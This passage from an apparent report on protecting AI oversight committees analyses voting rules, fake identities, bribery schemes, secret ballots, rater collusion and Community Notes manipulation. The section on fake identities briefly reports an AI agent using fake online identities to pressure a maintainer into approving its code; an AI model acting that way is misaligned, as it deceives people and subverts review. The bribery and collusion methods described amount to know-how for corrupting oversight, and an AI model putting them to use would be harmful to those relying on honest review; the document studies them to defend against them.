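So far we have assumed that an organisation knows only what share of its pool is dishonest. Sometimes it knows more, for example that one reviewer has worked there for 20 years and another joined last week under an unverified name. In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun look for the best way to use such knowledge when dishonest members can vote however they like and know the decision rule in advance.

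The Most Probable Realisation rule rests on the assumption that honest members always vote for the correct verdict. The organisation doesn't know who is honest, but it can estimate how probable each possible set of honest members is. The rule is to work out which sets of honest members could have produced the votes, then follow the verdict that the most probable of these sets voted for.

In one of their examples, three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being honest. Suppose the first votes no and the other two vote yes. If "no" is correct, the most probable explanation is that only the first member is honest, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 9.6%. If "yes" is correct, the most probable explanation is that only the other two are honest, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 8.4%. The rule therefore chooses "no". In this example it always follows the first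 member's vote, which guarantees a correct decision with a probability of 80% whatever the dishonest members do, compared with 78.8% for a majority vote.

Wang and colleagues prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee if each member's honesty is independent of the others'. When every member is more likely to be honest than not, the rule is the same as a weighted vote in which a member with probability *h* of being honest has weight log(*h*/(1 − *h*)).

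The two rules differ when a member is probably dishonest. A weighted vote gives that member a negative weight, treating their yes as evidence for no. But a dishonest member who knows this can vote the other way. In another of the paper's examples, the members' chances of being honest are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42, and the first two disagree. The weighted rule then lets the third member decide the outcome by voting against the option he wants, while Most Probable Realisation ignores his vote.

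The problem becomes much harder if dishonest members can influence who gets selected, because one member's honesty is then no longer independent of another's. If attackers tend to get onto a committee together, finding one dishonest member makes it more likely that there are others. An organisation would have to estimate a probability for every possible combination of honest members, and a committee of nine has 512.

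Finding the best rule could be impractical even if all those probabilities were known. Suppose the honest members could be either Ann and Bea or Carl and Dan. If Ann and Bea vote yes while Carl and Dan vote no, no rule can be right in both cases. A rule can guarantee a correct decision for two possible honest sets only if they share at least one member. The best fixed rule therefore comes from the collection with the highest combined probability in which every two sets share a member. Wang and colleagues prove that finding this collection is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large case. It is at least as hard as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another.

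An example with 11 members shows how much the voting rule can matter. There is a 12% chance that everyone is honest, a 55% chance that exactly one member is dishonest and a 33% chance that seven are, as might happen if attackers join as a team. A majority vote is guaranteed to be right only in the first two cases, or 67% of the time. The best fixed rule follows any ten members who agree, and also any four who agree if they include one particular member. It is guaranteed to be right 79% of the time. That member is no more trustworthy than the others, but requiring the same person in every group of four ensures that the groups always overlap.

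A rule that picks at random among all verdicts with at least four votes raises the guarantee further, to 83.5%. When seven members are dishonest, at most two verdicts can have four votes, so the rule has at least an even chance of picking the right one.

Wang and colleagues also tried several quicker methods in simulations with three to 11 members. Majority voting did worst, and a method that repeatedly improved an initial rule generally did best. An organisation would have trouble estimating the probabilities, a task Wang and colleagues leave to others. They also assume that honest members never err, which limits how well their results apply to committees that judge AI.

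### Fake identities

A low dishonest share is little assurance if one person can join the pool many times. If an attacker adds 250 fake accounts to a pool of 1,000 honest members, a fifth of the pool is dishonest. With 1,000 fake accounts, the attacker controls half the pool, and no committee size offers any protection.

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur argued that an open network cannot reliably prevent one person from joining under many identities unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. If participants can be identified only through their messages, the network can require each one to prove that it has some resource, such as computing power. But someone with ten times the resources of an ordinary participant can pass the test ten times, and if the tests take place at different times, he can reuse the same resources to pass even more. Letting existing members vouch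 for new ones also fails, because once he has enough fake members, they can vouch for more.

Proof of work is a resource test of this kind, in which participants must solve computational puzzles to obtain an identity. Jaiyeola and colleagues use it to keep the attacker's share of identities roughly equal to his share of computing power. They point out that such tests only limit the number of fake identities, and the network still has to tolerate those that remain. The test also burdens honest participants. For human reviewers, the equivalent might be a long training course, which would deter some honest volunteers as well.

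A trusted authority can do better by checking identity documents. An employer that draws reviewers from its own staff has already done this, so fake identities are mainly a problem for open pools of volunteers or online workers. For those pools, checking documents costs money, takes time, excludes people without the right papers, and creates a list of reviewers that an attacker could steal.

Personhood credentials are meant to avoid some of these drawbacks. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. That person can then use cryptography to prove this to other organisations without revealing their name. However, everyone has to trust the issuer, which could issue credentials for people who don't exist or refuse them to real people. If there are several issuers, one person may be able to collect a credential from each.

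Neither method shows that a person is honest. Someone with a genuine credential can sell it or let someone else use it, so an attacker may still control many votes, but he has to find a real person for each. That is an improvement over letting him create accounts for free, especially now that AI systems can create them too. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an AI agent had used fake online identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code, and that the maintainer refused.

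If an organisation can't verify identities, it can avoid treating suspicious accounts as independent. Wang and colleagues note that finding one fake account should lead people to suspect that others are fake too. Suppose three of nine reviewers joined on the same day and have always voted alike. Counting them as one member would limit the damage if one person controls all three, but it would take two votes away from honest people if they are colleagues who joined together and agree.

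## Bribery, agreements and the secrecy of votes

Random selection and identity checks determine who sits on a committee, but an attacker can still bribe honest members. The share of dishonest members then depends on the price of a vote, the attacker's budget and the risk that someone reports the offer.

### What a decision costs

The simplest estimate of the cost of bribing a committee is the number of votes needed multiplied by the price of each. If a committee of nine needs *q* = 5 votes to approve an output, and every member would sell a vote for £1,000, buying an approval costs £5,000. Increasing *q* to 7 raises that cost to £7,000 but lowers the cost of blocking an output from £5,000 to £3,000, because three refusals are then enough.

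The price of a vote also depends on how likely it is to change the committee's decision. A member compares the bribe with her loss from a bad approval multiplied by the chance that her vote is decisive. If that chance is small, she gives up little by voting for a bad output, even if she would hate to see it approved. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, makes a similar argument about blockchains. A small participant hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so spreading power among many small participants can make a majority cheaper to bribe.

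Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, calculate how little a buyer can pay for votes. In their basic example, a proposal needs two votes from a committee of three. If it passes, each member suffers a private loss between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer doesn't know these losses and wants to be certain of success.

If she bribes only two members, she needs both votes, so she must offer each the largest possible loss, 1, for a total of 2. Suppose instead that she makes the same offer to all three, and each votes yes if his loss is below some cutoff *v*. A member's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is exactly *v* therefore has an expected loss of 2*v*²(1 − *v*) from voting yes. This is at most 8/27, reached at *v* = 2/3, so all three will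 accept a bribe slightly above 8/27. The three bribes cost about 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two members.

For a committee of nine, their formula gives the following prices, as multiples of the largest loss a member could suffer:

| Votes needed (*q*) | Price of a certain approval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 9.0 |

Bribing a single reviewer would cost 1, so buying a majority vote among nine people costs only 30% more. The price nearly triples when *q* rises from 8 to 9, because under unanimity every member knows that her refusal would stop the output. But an attacker who wants to block a good output then has to buy only one vote.

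Louis-Sidois and Musolff also prove that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 50% more members than the threshold requires, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. When members' possible losses vary as widely as in the example, the cheapest plan is to bribe everyone, however large the committee is. Doubling both the committee and the threshold less than doubles the price, except under unanimity. These theorems apply to rational members who know what everyone has been offered, and nobody has tested the results on people who review AI.

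### The risk of being reported

An attacker also risks exposure. If each person he approaches reports the offer with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a plot needing five members stays secret with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and one needing 11 members with probability 0.8¹¹, or 9%.

A higher threshold therefore deters bribery even if the attacker has plenty of money. The risk of exposure also makes the cheap strategy above less attractive. Bribing all nine members of a committee with *q* = 5 may cost less than bribing five, but it lowers the chance of keeping the plot secret from 33% to 13%.

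The weak point is the assumption that people report independently. Colleagues share a manager and a complaints procedure, and they have all seen what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that in half of all organisations people trust the procedure and report with probability 0.38, while in the other half they are afraid and report with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.2, but a plot needing five members now stays secret 50% of the time and one needing 11 stays secret 40% of the time, so most of the benefit of the higher threshold is lost.

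An attacker can improve his chances by first approaching the members least likely to report him. Members may also stay silent because each expects someone else to speak up. An organisation can't learn much about this from past reports alone, because they leave out the offers nobody reported. Protecting people who report could do more good than adding a few votes to the threshold.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

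Some voting systems pay members for agreeing with the majority. Their designers hope that each member will tell the truth because they expect the others to do so. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to exploit these payments to attack the system, and credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

Suppose each member receives a reward, *P*, for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises *P* plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who votes for the wrong verdict, but only if that verdict loses. The argument assumes that members believe the promise, perhaps because an automatic contract holds the money, and that the attacker can find out how each member voted. It also assumes that members care only about their own earnings and that each decides alone.

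With *P* = £10 and ε = £1, a member's earnings are:

| | She votes for the right verdict | She votes for the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the right verdict | £10 | £11 |
| Most others vote for the wrong verdict | £0 | £10 |

Voting for the wrong verdict pays more in both rows, so she does not have to believe that the attack will succeed. If all the members reason this way, the wrong verdict wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker needs enough money to make his promise believable, but on a committee of nine with a simple majority, at most four members can be on the losing side, so £44 would be enough.

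Ending the reward for agreement would not solve the problem. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), an earlier theoretical paper, considers members who receive no such reward and all lose something if a bad proposal passes. The attacker offers each member a penny for a yes vote and promises to cover the member's whole loss as well if that vote is decisive. Each member then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. When all three members of a committee with *q* = 2 vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the attacker pays only three pennies.

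Dal Bó proves that this works for a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. The attacker must be able to make one member's payment depend on how the others voted. If he can pay only for a member's own vote, or only for the committee's decision, he must cover the full loss of *q* members to make voting yes their best choice regardless of what others do.

### Replies to the free bribe

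One possible defence is an appeal, in which a later vote decides which members of the first committee earned their reward. Bribing the first committee would then no longer be enough, assuming that the later vote is honest. Buterin points out that if members expect an attacker to buy some round in the distant future, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every earlier round. Corrupting thousands of rounds may therefore cost little more than corrupting one.

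Members could instead put down a large deposit and lose it if they vote with the minority, with the biggest penalties in close votes. An attacker then has to promise more than the deposit, so the defence works if no attacker has that much money. But on a committee that judges AI, the penalty would also punish an honest reviewer who spots a flaw that the others miss.

Buterin also considers a plan in which members split their votes so that the right verdict narrowly wins and the minority collects the bribe. The plan fails because each member would earn more by always voting for the wrong verdict.

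Members who care about the outcome, or about their own honesty, are a more promising defence. Suppose a member would give up as much as £50 to avoid voting against her judgement, and agreeing with the majority still pays £10. Even if she expects the wrong verdict to win, she would rather give up the £10 than vote for it. The attacker has to pay her more than £40 when he succeeds, so bribing five members like her costs over £200. If agreement paid £100, however, she would follow a corrupt majority without a bribe. An organisation that relies on its reviewers' integrity should therefore avoid paying them much for agreeing with one another.

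Buterin observes that Bitcoin's system of mining is open to the same argument and has survived anyway, possibly because enough participants are altruistic.

Voting together repeatedly could also help members resist bribes. In a single vote, a promise to refuse bribes is not binding, since each member still gains by breaking it. Members who expect to work together for years can punish a colleague who takes a bribe, provided they can discover who it was. However, a corrupt bloc can use the same long relationship to enforce loyalty among its own members.

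Dal Bó also suggests protecting the vote by letting members switch to unanimity after they have heard the attacker's offers. If any one member can trigger the switch, the attacker has to compensate everyone in full. If the switch needs unanimous support, he only has to compensate one member to prevent it. But on an oversight committee, a dishonest member who can trigger the switch alone could block every good output by demanding unanimity and then voting against it.

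### Open and secret ballots

The conditional bribes above work only if the attacker can learn how each member voted. With a secret ballot, a member can take the money, vote honestly and claim to have kept the bargain. The attacker can still offer a payment that depends on the committee's decision, but this is usually more expensive.

Dal Bó's model shows when secrecy raises the price of a bribe. Suppose a committee of three has *q* = 2, and each member would lose £100 if a bad output passed. Members also want to keep their seats, and the organisation dismisses anyone it sees approving a bad output. If the ballot is secret, the organisation can't tell who approved the output, so it dismisses all three.

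If a seat is worth £20, an attacker can buy the decision for about £60 in an open vote. He pays each member £20 for the lost seat and promises the other £100 only if that member's vote is decisive. A secret ballot raises the price to about £240, because he must compensate two members for both the seat and the £100. If a seat is worth £300, the price is about £800 either way. In that case open voting is better, because the organisation can dismiss the members who approved the bad output and keep the others. All of this assumes that the organisation eventually recognises a bad output.

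Small committees can't keep votes very secret. When an output needs unanimous approval and passes, everyone knows how everyone voted. An attacker who paid for five votes can also use a published count to check whether he got at least five. Publishing only the decision reveals less.

Secrecy also hides voting blocs from people who might expose them. Figure skating provides some evidence of this. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the sport's governing body made judges' scores anonymous. The scores remained public, but outsiders could not tell which judge had given which score.

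Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, when the judges' identities were public, with 23 from 2002 to 2004, when their scores were anonymous. He measured how much skaters benefited from having a judge from their own country on the panel. This advantage includes both the judge's own favouritism and any votes obtained from colleagues, so it can be estimated without knowing who gave each score. It grew slightly after the scores became anonymous, although the reform was meant to reduce collusion.

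This was an observational study of sports judges, and the reform also changed how scores were counted, so the increase may not be due to secrecy alone. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's scores again, and the sport ended anonymous judging in 2016.

His earlier comparison of winter sports suggests that who appoints the judges also matters. Ski-jumping judges tended to offset their colleagues' national bias, while figure-skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs. Biased judges were more likely to be picked for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose the judges, and less likely to be picked in ski jumping, where selection was central.

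An oversight committee could keep individual votes secret from outsiders but show them to an independent auditor. Members would then find it harder to prove to a buyer how they voted, and the auditor could still look for voting blocs. The auditor would also need protection from bribery.

### Reviewer rings at computer science conferences

Members can also trade votes without paying each other. Large computer science conferences choose papers by peer review, and many reviewers have submitted papers of their own. In a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Michael Littman described "collusion rings" whose members arranged to review and support one another's papers. The article does not measure how common these rings are.

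Most reviewers are honest in such a case, but each paper has only a few reviewers, and the colluders try to get assigned to the papers they want to influence. The share of dishonest members on a paper's committee can therefore be far higher than in the whole reviewer pool.

One countermeasure is to assign reviewers to papers partly at random. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that a conference could limit any reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper to 50% and still achieve over 90% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and papers. They tested this computationally on conference data, not with real colluders.

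Finding the rings is harder. In a 2024 study, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues simulated colluders in two realistic datasets of reviewers' requests for papers to review. In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection were assigned to as many as 30% of the papers written by other members of their ring. These results are a reason to limit what a ring can achieve rather than rely on catching it, at least when the conference has only reviewers' requests as evidence.

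### A disputed bet on Polymarket

Polymarket is a platform where people bet on future events. When bettors disagree about what happened, the decision can go to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Each token carries a vote, so buying more tokens gives a person more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that voters commit to a hidden vote, reveal it later, and lose some of their tokens if they vote incorrectly. In practice, voting incorrectly means voting with the minority, so the system rewards agreement, which the P + epsilon argument depends on.

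Disputes are rare, with Nechepurenko (2026) counting 1,604 among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. One of the best known concerned a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. According to CoinDesk (2025), the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and it resolved as "yes" although there was no official agreement. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

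Those facts are well established, but many users also alleged that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies an account with about 1.3 million tokens that voted "yes", but finds that none of the participants seems to have made a large profit. The vote does not reveal the account owner's motive, since someone who had honestly misread the rules would have voted the same way.

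*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. It adds that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when they can see large holders backing the wrong answer. Nechepurenko cautions that an address is not the same as an owner. One person may control several wallets, which would make power even more concentrated than these figures suggest, and a single wallet may hold tokens for many people.

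Some voters also have conflicts of interest. A Wall Street Journal analysis published in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. UMA's rules allow this. One member of a group that votes on behalf of other token holders admitted that he routinely bet on disputed markets while voting on them. He denied manipulation and argued that having money at stake made him research the question properly. The group dismissed him over allegations of earlier market manipulation. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

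None of these accounts reports a conditional bribe of the kind Buterin described. The UMA case shows that a voting system can concentrate power among people with a stake in its decisions, but not how often those people voted against their own judgement.

### Rotation and late disclosure

An attacker can still corrupt members after a fair random draw, but an organisation can give him less time by rotating them. Suppose he works on one member at a time and needs three months to corrupt each. On a permanent committee of nine, he controls five seats after 15 months. If the organisation replaces one member every month, so that each serves nine months, he never holds more than three seats at once. Rotation helps much less against someone who can buy a vote in a day. Rotation also weakens the protection that comes from repeated play, because members know they will soon stop working together.

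Keeping the members' names secret until they have voted forces an attacker to approach people who may not be on the committee. Suppose the committee has nine members drawn from a pool of 100, and *q* = 5. An attacker who knows the members needs to bribe only five people, but one who doesn't has to bribe 50 people in the pool for an even chance of getting a majority. If each person has the same independent 0.2 chance of reporting the offer, the probability that nobody reports is 33% for five offers and about one in 70,000 for 50. Here too, the attacker's odds would improve if the people he approached shared reasons for staying silent.

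This protection fails if a member contacts the attacker and offers to sell their vote. In computer networks that let participants prove they were selected, a corrupt member could show a buyer that proof before voting. An organisation can at least avoid issuing similar proof before the vote, and can collect votes soon after notifying members. It should still disclose the names afterwards, at least to an auditor, so that someone can check the draw and look for conflicts of interest.

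## Rating systems that learn whom to trust

Even if members' names and votes stay hidden from outsiders, the organisation can record how each member votes. After a few hundred outputs, the record may show that some members are careful, some approve nearly everything and some always vote together. The organisation could then give more weight to the votes of members who seem reliable. Most methods for doing this come from research on crowdsourcing, where a manager combines the answers of many online workers whose skill is unknown.

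### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

If the organisation knew the correct verdict on every past output, it could count each member's mistakes. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate the correct verdicts and the members' error rates together, using only the votes.

For a yes-or-no decision, their model describes each member with two probabilities: the chance that she approves a good output and the chance that she approves a bad one. Suppose these are 90% and 30%. Her approval is three times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, so it triples the odds that the output is good. Her refusal is seven times as likely for a bad output as for a good one, so it divides those odds by seven. If a member approves everything, both probabilities are 100% and her vote leaves the odds unchanged.

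To estimate these numbers, the organisation can begin by treating every majority verdict as correct. It measures how often each member agrees with those verdicts, weights the votes accordingly and gets a new set of verdicts. It then repeats the process until the verdicts stop changing.

Combining the members' odds in this way is valid only if they err independently. Colluders don't, and their agreement with one another can look like accuracy. Suppose a committee of seven has four honest members, each right 70% of the time. The other three always vote alike without regard to quality, so they are right half the time. A simplified version of the method, with a single accuracy figure for each member, gives these results:

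| | Actually right | Agrees with majority verdicts | Agrees with reweighted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest member | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Each colluder | 50% | 88% | 100% |

The colluders are usually on the winning side because they need only one honest member to agree with them. They therefore appear more accurate than the honest members, and their combined weight grows until they can outvote all four. From then on, they decide every verdict, so their record looks perfect. The plain majority was right about 62% of the time, but the reweighted committee does no better than chance.

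Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for colluders by comparing how often each pair of members agrees. If honest members err independently, their agreement rates follow a regular mathematical pattern, which colluders are likely to disturb. The method uses departures from this pattern to split the members into two groups, then merges the suspicious group's answers into a single vote.

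For yes-or-no questions, the method needs at least five honest members but can in principle tolerate many more dishonest ones. It assumes the dishonest members can't see the honest votes before casting their own. Honest reviewers who learned from the same handbook, and so make the same mistakes, could disturb the pattern and end up in the wrong group.

Splitting the members into two groups does not show which group is honest. To identify the honest group, Traganitis and Giannakis need to know either that one particular member is trustworthy or that most members are honest.

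### Why votes alone may not be enough

Suppose ten reviewers judge six outputs. Five usually approve A, B and C and refuse D, E and F, with an occasional slip. The other five do the reverse and slip equally often. One group is honest and the other is pretending to have different standards, but the voting record would look the same whichever group was honest. No formula can therefore identify the honest group from the votes alone, however many outputs the reviewers judge.

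*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this symmetry to explain why an organisation needs some information of its own when fewer than half of its raters are reliable. The dishonest raters can copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but apply it to different items. If they outnumber the honest raters, an organisation that sides with the larger group will trust the dishonest one.

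A trusted overseer can help identify the honest group by judging a few randomly chosen outputs herself. If she approves of A and B but not E, the first group is probably the honest one. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this method can work even when honest raters are a small minority.

The method relies on the honest raters being one large group that ranks the outputs in roughly the same order. If 20% of raters are honest, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, so the overseer only has to find out which group agrees with her. In a large system, two raters will rarely have judged the same outputs, which makes the groups hard to identify directly, so the method estimates the missing ratings from patterns across all the recorded ones.

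The theorem concerns choosing the best outputs from a large batch. Let *s* be the honest share of raters, β the share of outputs to be chosen, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With at least 99% probability, the chosen outputs are on average no more than ε worse than the true best ones, provided that each rater judges a number of random outputs proportional to

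1/(β*s*³ε⁴)

and the overseer judges a number proportional to

log(1/(*s*βε))/(βε²).

Neither the number of ratings needed from each rater nor the number needed from the overseer depends on the size of the batch, as long as the number of raters grows with it. Halving the honest share of raters multiplies the ratings needed from each rater by eight, but only slightly increases the number needed from the overseer. Halving ε multiplies each rater's work by 16 and hers by a little over four. The theorem leaves out the constants, so an organisation can't use it to work out whether she needs to check 50 outputs or 5,000.

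This is a much stronger result than a committee can get from votes on a single output. A pool in which fake accounts outnumber real people might still be useful if a trustworthy overseer checks a random sample of the outputs. She should do this after the raters have finished, because dishonest raters who knew which outputs she would check could rate only those honestly.

But the guarantee applies to the batch as a whole. If the overseer chooses 1,000 outputs with ε = 0.01, ten of them could be worthless, and an attacker may care about only one. The theorem also assumes that honest raters err independently, so an error they all share could still get through. The overseer's own judgement now defines what counts as reliable, so if she is dishonest, the method will find the raters who agree with her.

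### Scores instead of votes

Some committees give scores instead of votes, which lets a single dishonest member affect the result. Suppose an output needs an average of 6 out of 10. Four honest reviewers give it 4, 5, 5 and 6, and a dishonest one gives it 10. The average is 6, so the output passes. The median, or middle score, is still 5.

A dishonest minority can move the median, but only within the range of the honest scores. If the honest scores are 4, 5 and 6 and two dishonest reviewers give 10, the median rises from 5 to 6 and the output passes.

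When reviewers score several qualities, the geometric median is an alternative to taking a separate median for each. It treats each reviewer's scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Suppose most reviewers give an output about 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, while one gives it 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Both scores are within the permitted range, but the pair is far from everyone else's, so it affects the geometric median less than the mean.

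Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, tested this on language models that score AI responses. They proved that the geometric median can withstand corruption of just under half the scores, whereas even a small share of corrupted scores can move the mean arbitrarily far if scores have no limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, one member in nine can move the mean by at most about 1.1 points.

The researchers tested 13 models, mostly in committees of three, and replaced some of their scores with false ones. In one test, they used responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 and changed 30% of the models' scores to random extremes. A committee of three small models then had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single model, with nearly 18 times as many parameters as the committee, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption.

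The gap between the two methods was much larger when scores outside the scale were allowed. In one such test the mean's error was about 540 times the geometric median's, but a rating form that rejects impossible scores would prevent this. When the false scores averaged out near the middle of the scale, the two methods performed about equally well. The geometric median lost little accuracy when no corruption was added, with an error at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

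A committee of three can withstand only one corrupted score. If each score has an independent 30% chance of being corrupted, 22% of such committees will have at least two. The false scores in these experiments followed fixed patterns, so the results don't show how well the method resists someone who knows the rule and adapts to it.

A simpler option is the trimmed mean. If up to *f* experts may be dishonest, it drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest reports and averages the rest. With nine yes-or-no votes and *f* = 2, a vote of five to four becomes three to two, which gives an estimate of 60% that the answer is yes. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that no other rule for such estimates has a smaller worst-case gap between its average error and that of someone who knows which experts are honest and how their information is related.

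The proof applies only while the dishonest share stays below a limit that depends on how informative the honest experts are. Below that limit, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the dishonest share when that share is small, and adding experts does not reduce the gap if the share stays the same. Large committees did better in Condorcet's model because their members erred independently, an assumption Guo and Kong do not make.

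### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes combines several of these ideas. Its algorithm learns about the raters and the notes at the same time, and discounts agreement between raters who share a viewpoint. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula it uses to predict each rating:

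predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. In the full public data it was 0.17.
- Leniency is how much more or less generous a particular rater is than the others.
- Helpfulness is the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on who rates it.
- The last term is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative if they lean in opposite directions.

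The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm tends to attribute support for a note to a shared viewpoint rather than to helpfulness where it can. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

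To see the effect, suppose that all raters are equally lenient and have viewpoints of either +1 or −1, and ignore the penalty. Nine raters from one side call a note helpful and one from the other side does not. The formula fits these ratings exactly if the note's helpfulness is 0.33 and its viewpoint is 0.5:

0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0.

The note stays hidden although 90% of its raters liked it. If 60% of the raters on each side like another note, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.43, so X publishes it.

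A further step is meant to remove unreliable raters. The algorithm compares each rater's past ratings with the verdicts the notes received. If fewer than two thirds match, it leaves that rater's ratings out of the calculation.

### What happened when simulated raters were dishonest

Truong and colleagues ran the published algorithm on invented ratings because the public data don't show real raters' motives. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across raters and notes in the same pattern as on X. The researchers set the true helpfulness and viewpoint of every note themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

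They first added raters who, without coordinating, marked down notes that deserved publication. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Raters who did it only about 70% of the time had to make up just over 20% of the total to have the same effect.

These were false blocks. The rate of false approvals, meaning the share of unhelpful notes that passed, barely changed. All the notes on display were unhelpful only because the helpful ones had disappeared. The simulation shows how a minority can suppress good notes, but it does not test how many raters it takes to publish a bad one.

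In other simulations, the dishonest raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular political leaning. When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were almost unaffected. The share of targeted notes that it published, helpful or not, fell from around 20% to around 1%.

The biases of honest raters could make such an attack easier. Truong and colleagues varied how polarised the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other. Depending on the combination, coordinated raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted. When raters preferred to rate the other side's notes, the algorithm made fewer errors if everyone was honest, but was more vulnerable to a coordinated group.

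### Why the filter fails

The filter checks raters against verdicts that the raters themselves produced. When only a few raters are dishonest, the honest ones determine the verdicts, so the filter detects the dishonest ones and removes them. Once dishonest raters reach about 12%, they change enough verdicts that their ratings match the outcomes, and the filter no longer detects them. The committee of seven had the same problem, because the method measured the colluders' accuracy against a standard they had helped to set.

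In the simulations with coordinated raters, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it also removed many of the dishonest ones.

This is the researchers' main explanation for the collapse, but it can't be the only one, because the results hardly changed when they switched the filter off. Part of the reason may be that many helpful notes are close to the cut-off. In the simplified example above, if 12% of raters on each side switch from "helpful" to "not helpful", a note's helpfulness falls by 0.12, from 0.5 to 0.38. So a bloc too small to outvote the honest majority can still keep such a note hidden.

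Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. But an attack also makes the algorithm's estimates of a note's leaning less accurate, so the platform would need an independent way to classify notes. Checks by trusted people could provide this, for the same reason they helped with the two groups of five reviewers.

### How far to trust the simulation

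The simulation used the real algorithm and a realistic pattern of ratings, but it modeled the raters with simple equations. Their political views lay on a single scale, as the algorithm assumes. The dishonest raters could tell exactly which notes deserved publication, whereas real partisans would make mistakes. The code dates from June 2025, so the results don't cover changes X has made since.

In the simulation, suppressing helpful notes across the whole system took 12% of raters. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. Controlling that many would be a huge operation, although many of the 1.15 million may be inactive. Suppressing a single note would take far fewer, because real raters, unlike the simulated ones, can choose which notes they rate, and most notes get a few dozen raters at most.

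The algorithm made many mistakes even when all the simulated raters were honest. In the paper's baseline case, 30–40% of helpful notes were left unpublished and 30–40% of published notes were unhelpful, though elsewhere the paper puts the share of helpful notes left unpublished above 40% in every condition. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

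Many of the baseline errors were probably near misses, because published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. When 25% of raters coordinated, the published notes in the targeted group were 55% less helpful than they should have been.

Real raters see only a tiny fraction of the notes, and this sparse data may cause much of the problem. In a smaller test where each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished, although some other settings also differed. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, so their systems may have similar weaknesses, but neither company gives researchers access to its data or code.

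### Ratings that train a model

A dishonest vote that doesn't change the committee's decision has no effect on the output. But organisations also use ratings to train AI systems, where every rating can have some influence. The Community Writer, for example, learns from past ratings, so a dishonest rating could affect its later drafts even if it didn't change the status of the original note.

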